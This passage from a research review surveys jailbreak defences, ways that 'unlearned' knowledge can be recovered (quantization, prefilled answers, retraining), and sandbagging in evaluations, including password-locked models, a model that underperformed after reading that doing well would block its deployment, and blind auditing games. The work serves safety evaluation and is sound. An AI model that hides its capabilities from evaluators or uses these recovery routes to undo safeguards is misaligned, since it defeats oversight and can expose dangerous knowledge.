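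A multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge therefore measures what a model knows, but is weak evidence of whether it would refuse in normal use. A model with a high score may still refuse to share the information when asked directly, and a low score is good evidence of safety only if the model lacks the knowledge. Epifantsev and colleagues recommend reporting open-ended results alongside multiple-choice ones.

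### What a jailbreak can expose

A jailbreak changes the prompt but not the model's weights, so it can expose a dangerous ability the model already has but can't add a new one. Whatever the model then writes must come from its existing abilities and any information in the prompt.

This limits the damage. A model that has wrongly learned that soap is the main ingredient of a bomb, as in Winninger's example, will be just as wrong after a jailbreak. It also means the same weakness in refusal becomes more dangerous as models become more capable, even if the harmful compliance rate stays the same. A developer who wants to know the worst a model could do has to measure its ability separately from its tendency to comply.

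Larger models aren't consistently easier or harder to jailbreak. Chua and colleagues scored replies to four kinds of jailbreak on a scale from 0 (safe) to 1 (fully harmful). The average rose from 0.430 in Llama 3.1 8B to 0.618 in Llama 3.1 70B, but fell from 0.632 in Qwen2.5 7B to 0.523 in Qwen2.5 72B.

### Stronger refusal or a closer link to harm

Developers can respond to jailbreaks by training a model to refuse more, by linking refusal more closely to the recognition of harm, or by removing the dangerous knowledge. Chua and colleagues' method, HARC, takes the middle course. For a harmful request, it adds a penalty of

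max(0, 0.5 − harmfulness signal) + max(0, 0.5 − refusal signal)

where each signal is a cosine similarity with the corresponding direction. If a jailbreak leaves the harmfulness signal at 0.6 and lowers the refusal signal to 0.1, the penalty is 0 + 0.4, and training pushes the refusal signal up. For harmless requests, the penalty applies whenever either signal is above zero. The method applies the same penalties to the signals in the reply. It also trains the model on examples of refusals and discourages changes to its answers to harmless requests.

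The formula pushes both signals up on harmful requests and down on harmless ones. This is meant to teach the model to connect them, but the formula doesn't make one signal depend on the other.

The table compares HARC with other kinds of training against the same jailbreaks. Circuit breakers and representation bending change how a model represents harmful text, rather than only training it to produce refusals. The harm score is the average of a judge's ratings, so a score of 0.25 could mean that a quarter of the replies were fully harmful or that all of them were slightly harmful.

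| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: harm score | Llama 3.1 8B: harmless requests refused | Qwen2.5 7B: harm score | Qwen2.5 7B: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 0.430 | 10.9% | 0.632 | 9.1% |
| Examples of refusals | 0.157 | 23.9% | 0.257 | 33.9% |
| Preference training (DPO) | 0.067 | 48.8% | 0.324 | 16.5% |
| Circuit breakers | 0.120 | 11.3% | 0.509 | 5.7% |
| Representation bending | 0.078 | 87.8% | 0.019 | 100% |
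| HARC | 0.092 | 3.5% | 0.133 | 2.6% |
| HARC, then DPO | 0.015 | 10.0% | 0.260 | 5.7% |

Training a model simply to refuse more reduces harmful answers, but it also makes the model refuse many more harmless requests. Representation bending is the extreme case, because the model refuses everything, which makes it safe but useless. In this comparison, HARC best balances refusing harmful requests with answering harmless ones, and it left average scores on general tests roughly unchanged.

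Much of HARC's benefit comes from its refusal examples and its protection for harmless answers, rather than from the penalties on the two signals. Chua and colleagues trained versions with only the examples and the protection. On the three kinds of jailbreak in that test, these versions achieved about 70% of the full method's reduction in Llama and about half in Qwen. Adding the penalties produced the rest of the reduction and also led to fewer mistaken refusals.

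HARC was least effective against the kind of jailbreak that left both signals near their harmless levels. Harm scores for that kind fell only from 0.350 to 0.290 in Llama and from 0.417 to 0.340 in Qwen. Strengthening the link between recognition and refusal helps little if the model doesn't recognise the harm. The trade-off between reducing harm and answering acceptable requests was also worse in larger models. In Qwen2.5 72B, the average harm score fell from 0.523 to 0.148, but refusals on two sets of requests that it should answer rose from 0.4% to 3.5% and from 2.7% to 14.8%.

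Chua and colleagues tested HARC only against existing jailbreaks, not ones designed to defeat it. They also tested what happens if an attacker can retrain the model. In Llama, about 160 harmful examples undid the defence, about as many as it took to undo ordinary refusal training, while circuit breakers remained partly effective until about 400. They think this is because HARC changes only a narrow part of the model's activations, which is also how it avoids harming other abilities. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) found a similar conflict in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, which compared three ways of training refusal in three models. None of the methods spread refusal widely through the network and kept it easy to correct with small edits without reducing general ability.

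A developer could also use the model's harmfulness signal to detect harmful prompts, without changing how the model refuses. Zhao and colleagues' version, Latent Guard, correctly classified 75% of one group of jailbreak prompts for the Qwen2 model, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model built to detect harmful content. Latent Guard also kept working after training made the model accept harmful requests. But this method depends on the model representing the request as harmful, so it may miss the jailbreaks that were hardest for HARC. Unusual wording could also defeat it if the signal depends partly on trigger words.

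All of these defences leave the dangerous knowledge in the model, where a new jailbreak or a little retraining may make it usable again. Removing the knowledge would protect against both if it were really gone, but would also prevent legitimate uses, such as in medical research or computer security. Chua and colleagues didn't include removal in their comparison.

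## What remains after a model is trained to forget

Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as private information or dangerous technical details. Developers use it because retraining from scratch on filtered text is expensive. After unlearning, a model usually fails questions about the targeted topic, but this doesn't show whether the training deleted the knowledge or only stopped the model from expressing it.

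### A signal below the threshold

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied this question in a network small enough to trace completely. It compresses 16 features into four numbers and then tries to reconstruct all 16. Each output passes through a ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero:

output = max(0, score + bias)

The score depends on the input, while the bias is a fixed number learned in training. Suppose one output should measure how strongly feature B is present, and unlearning suppresses it by lowering its bias from −0.2 to −1. The scores below are made up.

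| Input | Score | Output with bias −0.2 | Output with bias −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B strongly present | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| B weakly present | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| No B, but interference from other features | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Nothing present | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the lower bias, the output is always zero, but the scores underneath still differ. Restoring the old bias makes the difference visible in the output again. The recovery is only partial because a bias shifts every score by the same amount, so the input with interference still ranks above the one with a weak B.

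Samanta and colleagues trained 100 networks in which feature B shares an axis with feature A, which points the opposite way. They then penalised B's output without changing the encoder, the part that compresses the input. After this suppression, the AUC for detecting B was 0.505, where 0.5 is chance. Restoring the one bias raised it to 0.815, compared with about 0.85 in similar networks before suppression. At a threshold that gave about 1% false alarms, the restored output detected 35.5% of inputs containing B.

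Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value also made the output larger, but the output for B was then highest when only A was present, and the AUC fell to 0.159. A larger output counts as a recovered ability only if it still distinguishes inputs with B from inputs without it.

The hidden signal survived partly because the encoder was frozen. When the encoder could change as fast as the rest of the network, restoring the bias gave an AUC of 0.501, which is near chance. A more flexible probe could still detect B with an AUC of 0.722, down from 0.931 before suppression, but a little added noise reduced this to chance. In a network with an extra trainable layer, restoring the bias raised the AUC only from 0.509 to 0.538. When GELU, a smooth function, replaced the ReLU, suppression shrank the output about twentyfold but left the AUC at 0.851, so the output still carried the signal without a restored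 bias.

Training on the other features could also reduce B's contribution to the compressed numbers. After suppression, the researchers unfroze the encoder and trained only the other 15 outputs. B's contribution fell by almost 99%, because it was only disturbing the other predictions. The contribution didn't change when B was absent from the training inputs.

Even this tiny network can therefore hide a feature, weaken it or only reduce its effect on the output, depending on which parts can change. Samanta and colleagues say their study does not establish that unlearning in language models follows the same dynamics.

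### Recovering facts about invented authors

Many unlearning experiments on language models use TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors. Since the authors don't exist, a model can learn about them only if researchers train it on the set.

Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, translated TOFU, a set of questions and answers about fictional authors, from English into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B on these facts, then trained the models to prefer replies like "I don't know" to the right answers about two of the fictional authors. When Qwen learned and unlearned the facts in English, its score on English questions about those two fell from 93 to 3 out of 100.

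A copy of Qwen that had learned the facts in Turkish scored 99 in Turkish but only 11 in English. Training it to forget them in English still lowered its Turkish score by 55 points. Xiang and colleagues think the languages share an internal representation of the facts. They think unlearning leaves this representation mostly intact and mainly changes the later layers that produce the answer.

To test this, they trained another copy to forget different authors and measured how this changed its activations. They then subtracted that change from the activations of the model that had forgotten the original two authors. In English, this recovered about half of the lost performance in Qwen and about 90% in Gemma. Random vectors of the same size produced much smaller and less consistent gains. The adjustment also recovered some answers in the other four languages, although they had computed it from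 English questions alone.

The adjustment came from questions about other authors, so it probably didn't supply the missing facts. But Xiang and colleagues chose its strength using the forgotten questions themselves, so the recovery rates are upper estimates. The main unlearning method was DPO, which had also left GPT-2's toxic neurons almost unchanged. Here it taught the model to say "I don't know", which seems especially likely to hide knowledge. Results were similar for two methods that directly lower the probability of the right answer.

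### Forgetting how the answer begins

Unlearning may suppress the wrong part of an answer. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) started with a version of Llama 2 7B that could answer questions about TOFU's fictitious authors, and trained it to forget ten of them. One question asks for the full name of the author born in Kuwait City on a certain date. The answer begins with a stock phrase, "The full name of the fictitious author", repeats the place and date, and ends with the name, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti.

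The researchers measured the model's loss separately on the stock wording and on the names. As unlearning went on, the loss on the wording rose faster than the loss on the names. When they supplied the answer's opening and let the model continue from "is", it produced the right name about 90% of the time. The opening contained no part of the name, so the name must still have been stored in the model. The percentage is rough because there were only ten forgotten authors.

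In one test, retraining restored forgotten names only when the model practiced the form of the answer. Training for 23 steps on name questions about other authors restored 80% of the forgotten names. The same amount of training on other kinds of questions about the forgotten authors restored none, even though those questions often contained the names.

Yoon and colleagues then reworded the questions in many ways before unlearning, so that the model could not succeed by suppressing one stock phrase. After enough unlearning, supplying the opening no longer produced any names, and retraining on other authors no longer restored them. The model also kept more of its knowledge about the remaining authors. These results are encouraging, but they show resistance only to the recovery methods the researchers tried.

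Changing only the question can also bring back forgotten answers. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, added a short instruction telling the model to focus on certain words in the question. Averaged over six unlearning methods, this recovered 51.2% of forgotten answers about news articles and 30.7% about the Harry Potter books, compared with 33.8% and 15.3% from sampling varied answers. The researchers tried different sets of words for each question, so some recovered answers may be lucky guesses.

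### Asking indirectly

A model that won't name a person's country may still say which continent the country is in. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, built a benchmark around such indirect questions, using general facts and the Harry Potter books. They tested six unlearning methods on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 14B and Qwen3 32B, and defined forgetting as

forgetting = 1 − (accuracy after unlearning) / (accuracy before unlearning)

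Gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the right answer less likely, produced 72.0% forgetting on direct questions in Llama but only 33.3% on questions that require ruling out alternatives. Another method produced 59.0% forgetting on direct questions and 27.6% on questions that require reasoning backwards from a false consequence. Some methods made the model more accurate on certain indirect questions than before unlearning. Failure to delete a fact can't explain an improvement, so the scores must also reflect side effects or noise.

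Indirect questions can also overstate how much a model retains. A question that rules out alternatives may reveal part of the answer, and a model may infer a forgotten fact from others it retains. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) addresses this inference by also removing the facts it relies on. This makes forgetting more complete but removes more knowledge.

Qian and colleagues also tried three ways of recovering answers without new training. One was quantization, which rounds the weights to fewer possible values, usually to save memory. On direct questions, it recovered 85.7% of the answers Llama had lost to gradient ascent. According to the researchers, unlearning changes the weights so slightly that rounding can erase the change. But quantization recovered none of the answers Qwen3 32B had lost to another unlearning method.

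Methods that prevented recovery tended to do more damage. In Llama, a method called PALU kept every recovery rate at or below 12.9%, but the model's score on a reasoning test fell to about half its original level. RMU, which disrupts the model's internal representation of the topic, preserved 99.2% of the reasoning score but allowed up to 76.3% of answers to return.

### Did the test teach the answer?

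An attempt to recover knowledge from a model may instead teach the model that knowledge. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) raised this objection in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, and tested it on Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed. They trained the model on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's fictitious authors, and its accuracy also rose on questions it hadn't seen. Phi-1.5 couldn't have learned about these authors before the experiment, so the questions must share patterns that help a model guess.

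Feng and colleagues argue that prompts can carry information too. They trained a copy of Llama 3.2 1B until it memorised the answers to a test, then used that copy to search for a string of tokens that led to correct answers. Adding the string to the questions raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. They conclude that the string supplied knowledge, though it may also have helped the model use knowledge it already had.

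Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, had already proposed a test that avoids most of this problem. It defines a fact as deleted only if the weights contain no information about it, or formally, if the weights and the fact have zero mutual information. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, a model that had truly lost the date would have the same weights, apart from random variation in training.

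Nobody can check this directly, so the test works as follows:

1. Choose a set of facts that give no clues about one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
2. Train the model to forget all of them.
3. Retrain it on most of the facts.
4. Test it on the rest.

Knowing when one event happened doesn't reveal when an unrelated one did. If retraining brings back the untrained facts, the model must have kept information about them. Deeb and Roger retrained on 628 facts and tested on another 157, and they compared the unlearned model with the original model after the same retraining:

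recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy) / (original model's accuracy)

With Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods, the recovery rate for knowledge from pretraining was at least 88% when unlearning had done little damage to other abilities. This rate overstates how much knowledge survived, because a model can guess some answers correctly. If the original model scored 80% on four-option questions, a model that knew nothing would score 25% by guessing, for a recovery rate of 31%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean an accuracy of 70.4%, which is about 83% of the way from guessing to the original score.

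Some facts in the test may not be fully independent, so Deeb and Roger also used randomly generated birthdays, which no pattern could help predict. They first had to teach these birthdays to the model. Their results suggest that facts taught this way are harder to recover than facts from pretraining. If so, experiments on TOFU may make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for facts learned in pretraining.

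The test can also miss knowledge that the unlearned model still has. If the model fails on the facts left out of retraining, it may have lost them, or it may still be suppressing them despite being retrained on others.

*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) reports a result in toy networks that may help explain why learning some facts can bring back others. Training on unrelated data moved the weights back along the path they had taken during erasure, more consistently than random drift would explain.

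### Comparing with a model that never learned

*PrivUn* (2026) shows why a recovery rate needs a baseline from a model trained without the target information. Fine-tuning recovered 53% to 66% of the private details that several unlearning methods had supposedly removed. The same procedure recovered 60.6% from the model before unlearning and only 13.1% from a model retrained without the details. Something other than memory can therefore account for about 13 percentage points of the recovery, but not for most of it.

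The baseline can also be high. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) describes image classifiers retrained without one of ten categories. Their accuracy on the missing category was 0% at first and between 12% and 54% after an attempt at recovery. Someone who saw only the later accuracy could easily conclude that the category had been hidden, when the classifier had never learned it.

### Keeping the knowledge out from the start

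The best evidence of lasting resistance comes from changes to pretraining. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested models whose pretraining text had no documents on biology topics with dangerous uses. The models performed poorly on a test of that knowledge and withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Their general ability was unaffected. Developers of biological models already use this approach. The training data for the genome model Evo 2, for example, excludes viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants (*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, 2026).

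Filtering looks much weaker when measured by how much fine-tuning it takes to undo. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained language models with 113 million to about 1 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text, then counted how many tokens of medical research articles a model needed in fine-tuning to predict such articles as well as a model trained on the unfiltered text.

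The paper's own method adds active suppression to filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model takes one step that makes it worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. The table shows how many million tokens it took to undo each method.

| Method | 113M parameters | 224M | 521M | 1,030M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
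| Filtering documents, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

Suppression during pretraining made the largest model about 20 times as hard to retrain as filtering alone did. Applying RMU after pretraining helped much less. The advantage of suppression during pretraining grew with model size, while the harm to general text prediction stayed small. Performance fell more in biology than in other subjects, which is unsurprising given biology's overlap with medicine.

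But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text used to pretrain that model, so someone with medical articles could still undo the protection with little training. Filtering alone stopped working after about 100,000 tokens here but lasted through 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, though the models, subjects and measures all differ. Predicting medical articles depends partly on their style and vocabulary, which a model may pick up long before it learns the facts needed to pass a test. Glarou and Jaggi's suppressed models caught up with the unfiltered model at predicting articles well before fine-tuning ended, but at the end they were still worse than the filtered models on medical questions.

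These experiments mostly measure how hard it is to learn a subject, rather than whether knowledge of it is hidden. The difficulty of learning may be more useful to know when a model's weights are public, because anyone can keep training it.

Pretraining methods can't help with models that already exist. For those models, *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) reports progress with a different way of updating the weights. After fine-tuning on a tenth of the forgotten data, a model unlearned with the best version of this method stayed close to one that had never seen the data. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) describes other methods that prepare for later fine-tuning by simulating it during unlearning. Larger or different recovery attempts might still defeat these defences.

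### Claims that a capability is absent

A low score after unlearning is weak evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability. The model may still give the answer if someone asks indirectly, supplies the first few words of the answer, or retrains the model on other facts. It could also be sandbagging (see the next section).

A developer can make a stronger case by training a comparison model without the relevant material and applying the same recovery attempts to both. If the unlearned model does no better than the comparison model, unlearning has removed everything those attempts can detect. Training a comparison model is practical for small models but very expensive for the largest ones. Nearly all the evidence on unlearning comes from models with 32 billion parameters or fewer.

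The strength of the test should also depend on who has access to the model. Users of a hosted model can usually change only their prompts, so varied and indirect questions are the most relevant test. If the weights are public, the developer should also report how much fine-tuning it takes to restore the capability or teach it again.

The opposite mistake is to treat every recovered fact as a recovered capability. A right answer, such as one to Epifantsev and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, doesn't show that the model could carry out a dangerous task.

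## Capabilities hidden during evaluation

Developers test new models for dangerous abilities, such as finding security flaws in software, partly to decide what safeguards a release needs. A low score is reassuring only if the model did about as well as it can. A model may score below its ability because the prompt was poorly worded, because it refused, or because components that serve other tasks interfered. It may also be sandbagging, which means underperforming because someone instructed or trained it to, or as a strategy of its own.

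Refusals are usually visible in the answer. If poor prompting caused a low score, a better prompt should raise it. Interference should lower performance as much in ordinary use as in a test. Sandbagging is harder to recognise, because a deliberate mistake can look the same as an unintentional one. The best sign of sandbagging is a score that depends on whether the prompt resembles a test.

Recent models can sometimes tell that they are being tested. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which leading models showed awareness of being evaluated and behaved differently during evaluations. A model that sandbagged only on tests would need this ability, though a model can recognise a test without underperforming on it.

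### Models built to underperform

When a model sandbags without being made to, nobody knows what it would otherwise have scored. Researchers therefore mostly study models that they have made to underperform, whose hidden ability they can measure directly. The simplest method is to prompt the model to answer wrongly.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) introduced a version that doesn't need such an instruction. They trained models with about 7 billion parameters to do a task well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't.

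Under one definition, a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A prompt that asks for a professional translation is reasonable, but one that includes a French–English dictionary is not, because it supplies part of the ability. The capability is hidden from anyone who doesn't know a prompt that works. Evaluators can show that a model has a capability with one successful prompt, but they can't show that it lacks one because they can't try every prompt.

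In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) made some password-locked models harder to unlock by adding circuit breaking, the jailbreak defence described in an earlier section. Here it changes the model's internal representations whenever the password is absent.

### Recovering the ability by training

Elicitation means trying to bring out a model's best performance. Further training on correct answers works well on password-locked models. On tasks that require long answers, such as writing code, Greenblatt and colleagues often recovered most of the hidden performance with a single demonstration. They needed a few hundred demonstrations for the multiple-choice test MMLU, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries much less information than a worked solution. Training on one subject usually unlocked others, even when each had its own password.

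Low-quality demonstrations from a weaker model often left performance far below the full level, no matter how many the researchers used.

If nobody can supply correct answers but someone can recognise them, reinforcement learning is an alternative. In one version, the model produced 640 attempts per round and then trained on the 64 best, for 50 rounds. This works only if the locked model sometimes succeeds. If it solves 5% of problems, the first round produces about 32 right answers. If it solves one in a million, all 50 rounds together have only about a 3% chance of producing even one. Consistent with this, Greenblatt and colleagues found that reinforcement learning recovered most of the performance on code but did much worse on math, where the locked models imitated a model that was very bad at math.

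Locks added after ordinary training may be unusually easy to undo. In a toy task, models trained to underperform from the start needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models locked later, although the number needed was still small.

### Adding noise to the weights

Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, added random noise to models' weights, expecting it to disrupt sandbagging before it destroyed the underlying skill. They tried 100 noise levels with five random seeds each, then calculated

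improvement ratio = (best score with noise) / (score without noise)

The ratio was between 1.00 and 1.14 for models told to answer well, and between 1.18 and 10.29 for models told to underperform. Two password-locked models had ratios of 3.12 and 5.00.

A large ratio doesn't always mean that the skill has returned. Suppose a model told to answer wrongly scores 10% on four-option questions. If noise makes its answers random, it will score about 25%, for a ratio of 2.5. The original 10% would already show that the model was hiding the skill, because a model can score that far below chance only if it can tell which answers to avoid.

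One case involved no instruction to underperform. Mistral Large, a model with about 120 billion parameters, was prompted to do its best on math problems, but then read a developer's note saying it would not be deployed if it did too well. Its accuracy fell, and noise raised it by a factor of 1.515. When the note instead said the model would not be deployed if it did badly, the factor was 1.075. This case is closer to a model sandbagging on its own, though the researchers wrote the note and made sure the model opened it. Each factor comes from a single measurement.

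### Blind tests by UK auditors

These experiments show that researchers can recover an ability they already know is there. In a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor and colleagues tested whether auditors without that knowledge could identify sandbagging models. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and a blue team tried to find which ones did.

The red team made the task hard. One sandbagger, Cedar, was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained to imitate an 8-billion-parameter one unless it saw a password, so its mistakes looked like those of a genuinely weaker model. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking challenges. Its password was a two-space indentation in its tool description instead of the usual four spaces.

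The blue team first spent 160 person-hours on transcripts, prompts and probes, and classified only one of the five models correctly. They judged Cedar to be benign, although it was hiding capabilities, and wrongly judged that all three benign models were hiding them. One of those three was the same small Llama model that the team was using as a trusted reference, with added layers that did nothing.

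Prompting misled the blue team most. They tried a range of system prompts, including Bible verses, but benign models often improved as much as sandbagging ones. Probes for deception correctly gave high readings on Cedar, but they also responded to double negatives, a harmless habit that the red team had trained into Oak and one of the benign models. The blue team didn't trust the probes enough to use them as a basis for their decisions.

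In a second phase, the blue team had 80 more person-hours and could train the models. Training on a single correct demonstration per task brought Cedar back to at least its full performance, and the team identified it. The team still got only two models right. They had no time to train Oak on the hacking challenges, and training it on other tasks revealed nothing.

A later test showed that training on one demonstration would have raised Oak's score on those challenges by about 35 percentage points. The password raised it by only 13 points, so training did more than remove the sandbagging. Training also raised a benign model's score on hard science questions by 10 points. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it, and they recommend training on the task itself as a precaution.

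Adding noise worked poorly on Cedar and Oak. The improvement ratio averaged 1.09 on tasks where the models sandbagged and 1.04 where they didn't, whereas the researchers had typically seen about 2 in models told to underperform. A method that works on instructed sandbagging can therefore fail on a model trained to imitate a weaker one. The study had only one blue team and ten models, including five from an easier trial game, so it can't give reliable detection rates.

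### A graph of attention heads

A November 2026 study from Dartmouth College, *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, looks for signs of sandbagging in how attention heads work together. It borrows a method from neuroscience, in which researchers treat two brain regions as connected if their activity rises and falls together. The steps are:

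1. Give a model the same 400 MMLU questions twice, once with a prompt to answer correctly and once with a prompt that gives it an incentive to answer wrongly.
2. Record the output of every attention head at the last token of the prompt.
3. Measure how closely each pair of heads varies together across the questions.
4. Link the 25% of pairs with the strongest relationship, separately for each prompt.
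5. Sort the heads into groups, using honest answers to a different set of questions, and count the links within groups.

The strength of the relationship between two heads is

strength = −½ × sum of ln(1 − ρ²)

where each ρ is a correlation between a pattern in one head's output and a matching pattern in the other's. A correlation of 0.5 adds 0.14 to the total and a correlation of 0.9 adds 0.83, so strong correlations count for much more.

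The researchers tested four models with 20 to 70 billion parameters and four methods of grouping heads. In all 16 comparisons, there were fewer links within groups when the models sandbagged. With one grouping method, the average head in Mistral 24B had within-group links to 7.0% of all other heads when the model was honest and 5.9% when it sandbagged. The total number of links is fixed, so the number of links between groups must have increased.

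The 16 results are not independent, because the four methods analyse the same four pairs of graphs. If the direction of change were random, all four models would show a fall about one time in 16. A control makes chance a much less likely explanation. Rewording the honest prompt changed the share of links by at most 0.24 percentage points, while sandbagging lowered it by 0.31 to 1.66.

### Ablating the heads that lost links

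The Dartmouth researchers then chose the heads that had lost the most links within their groups and zeroed their outputs at the last token of the prompt. For comparison, they ablated random sets of the same size: 20 drawn from anywhere in the model, 20 with the same number of heads in each layer as the chosen set, and 20 with similar numbers of links.

In all 16 combinations, ablating the chosen heads recovered more accuracy than the average for each control. When the model was instructed to answer honestly, the same ablation lowered its accuracy by at most 1.25 points. The recovery resembles the gains from removing heads on ordinary tasks, but here the researchers knew in advance that the prompt was lowering the models' accuracy.

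The table shows accuracy on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. It includes two prompting methods for comparison. One starts the model's reply with a phrase that commits it to the right answer, and the other adds five correctly answered examples.

| Model | Told to underperform | Heads ablated | Reply started | Reply started, heads ablated | Five examples | Five examples, heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
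| Mistral 24B | 24.25% | 53.00% | 30.75% | 36.75% | 15.58% | 19.42% |
| Qwen3 32B | 27.25% | 64.75% | 67.75% | 68.00% | 73.00% | 76.50% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.50% | above all control averages | 27.75% | 31.75% | 20.00% | 47.08% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 47.25% | above all control averages | 42.25% | 59.25% | 51.33% | 56.08% |

Mistral's 53% is too high to come from random answers, and ablating random heads left it at about 22%. But the recovery was incomplete. Mistral reached 71.35% when the researchers trained a small adjustment to the chosen heads on four demonstrations, too few to have taught it that much general knowledge.

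The benefit also depends on the set-up. On the full MMLU test of 13,228 questions, ablation raised Mistral's accuracy by only 12 to 18 points, depending on how the researchers measured the relationship between heads. Mistral scored lower when they both ablated heads and started its reply than when they only ablated heads. In Qwen, starting the reply worked so well that ablation added almost nothing, and ablating random heads while starting the reply worked just as well.

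### What the removed heads might do

These heads may suppress the right answer, as head 10.7 in GPT-2 small suppresses a repeated word, or they may pass on the instruction to underperform. The second explanation seems at least as likely, because the researchers ablated the heads only at the last token, where the model chooses its answer. Attention heads bring information there from earlier in the prompt, including the instruction. Ablating them could therefore have much the same effect as deleting the instruction, even if no component suppresses the answer itself.

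In the two models tested, control prompts to refuse or to answer at random changed the share of links within groups by at most 0.21 points, so the drop isn't a reaction to every unusual instruction. A prompt that openly asks for wrong answers as a game would be a better comparison, because it contains a similar instruction without any reason to deceive an evaluator. The researchers say they haven't established that the graphs and sandbagging are causally related.

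Models trained to underperform provide another check, because their prompts don't tell them to underperform. On four password-locked or circuit-broken Mistral models, ablating the heads in addition to using either prompting method raised accuracy by at most 1.4 points. This is consistent with the heads mainly carrying an instruction. But the prompting methods may have left little accuracy for ablation to recover in some of these models, and the researchers had to choose the heads without a comparison run in which the model didn't underperform.

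Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, offer more direct evidence that sandbagging can work through a signal. They propose that early layers write an intent to underperform into the residual stream, and a later layer reads it and selects an answer. They tested this with science questions on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Some models were prompted to underperform, and others had a password lock. A third kind had been trained by reinforcement learning to answer wrongly whenever the prompt mentioned an evaluation, and it did so even when the wording had not appeared in training.

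They found the direction along which the average honest and sandbagging activations differ, then set the stream's value along this direction to its honest average at a single layer. They measured

recovery = (accuracy after the edit − sandbagging accuracy) / (honest accuracy − sandbagging accuracy)

The edit recovered at least 70% of the lost accuracy in 28 of 33 runs, with a median of 96%. It worked best near the layer where the model wrote the sandbagging signal most strongly. Edits made after the model had settled on an answer came too late. This looks like gating, because the model could still answer correctly until a signal determined its answer. The Dartmouth heads could help carry such a signal, but neither study tests this.

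The same edit failed in all 15 runs on circuit-broken models, where median recovery was 5% or less. Inserting the stored activations that the password produces did work, and has the same effect as putting the password in the prompt. Even a wrong password in a similar format restored full accuracy.

Both studies start by comparing honest and sandbagging runs, but an evaluator who suspects an unfamiliar model of sandbagging may have no run known to be honest. A model that sandbags for its own reasons may also work differently from one that follows an instruction or a trained rule. It might have to reason about when to underperform, which could make it easier to catch if it wrote the reasoning down. Or it might adapt to resist elicitation.

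### A detector that missed every case

Researchers may know where to intervene in a network but not be able to tell when they should. Xun (2026), in *Located but Not Releasable*, studied this problem in a transformer with 25.7 million parameters. The model reads data about several variables and predicts what would happen if someone changed one of them. Sometimes the data are misleading, as when patients who take a helpful drug die more often because they were sicker to begin with. In such cases the model followed the misleading correlation, although a probe could read the true causal structure from its activations.

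Xun copied activations into two of the model's layers from matching runs in which it behaved correctly. This changed the model's behaviour 89% as much as removing the misleading data would. Only 48 of 608 cases were suitable for this test, and the method works only if a correct run is already available.

A practical system would have to detect on its own when to intervene, so Xun trained a detector for the misleading cases. It raised no false alarms in preliminary tests. In the final test, it missed all 2,400 outputs that needed the intervention and fired on 6.9% to 7.3% of those that didn't. Xun first thought the intervention hadn't helped, but then found in the logs that it had never run on the outputs that needed it.

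Xun next removed the detector and applied a simpler intervention to every case, adding a direction to the activations at the same place. To measure the result, he fitted

predicted effect = a × true effect + b

A perfect model would have a = 1 and b = 0. The intervention lowered b from 0.382 to 0.264, missing the target of 0.08. It also lowered a from 0.82 to 0.57, so the model responded less to the true effect. Copying whole activations had worked, but this simpler substitute did not, even with no detector present.

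This tiny model wasn't sandbagging, and a single experiment doesn't show how often such detectors fail. Still, given this result, evaluators who hope to apply a method like the Dartmouth ablation only when a model seems to be underperforming should check how often their detector triggers on the cases it is meant for. If the ablation barely lowers an honest model's accuracy, they could apply it to every question and wouldn't need a detector.

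### What evaluators can infer

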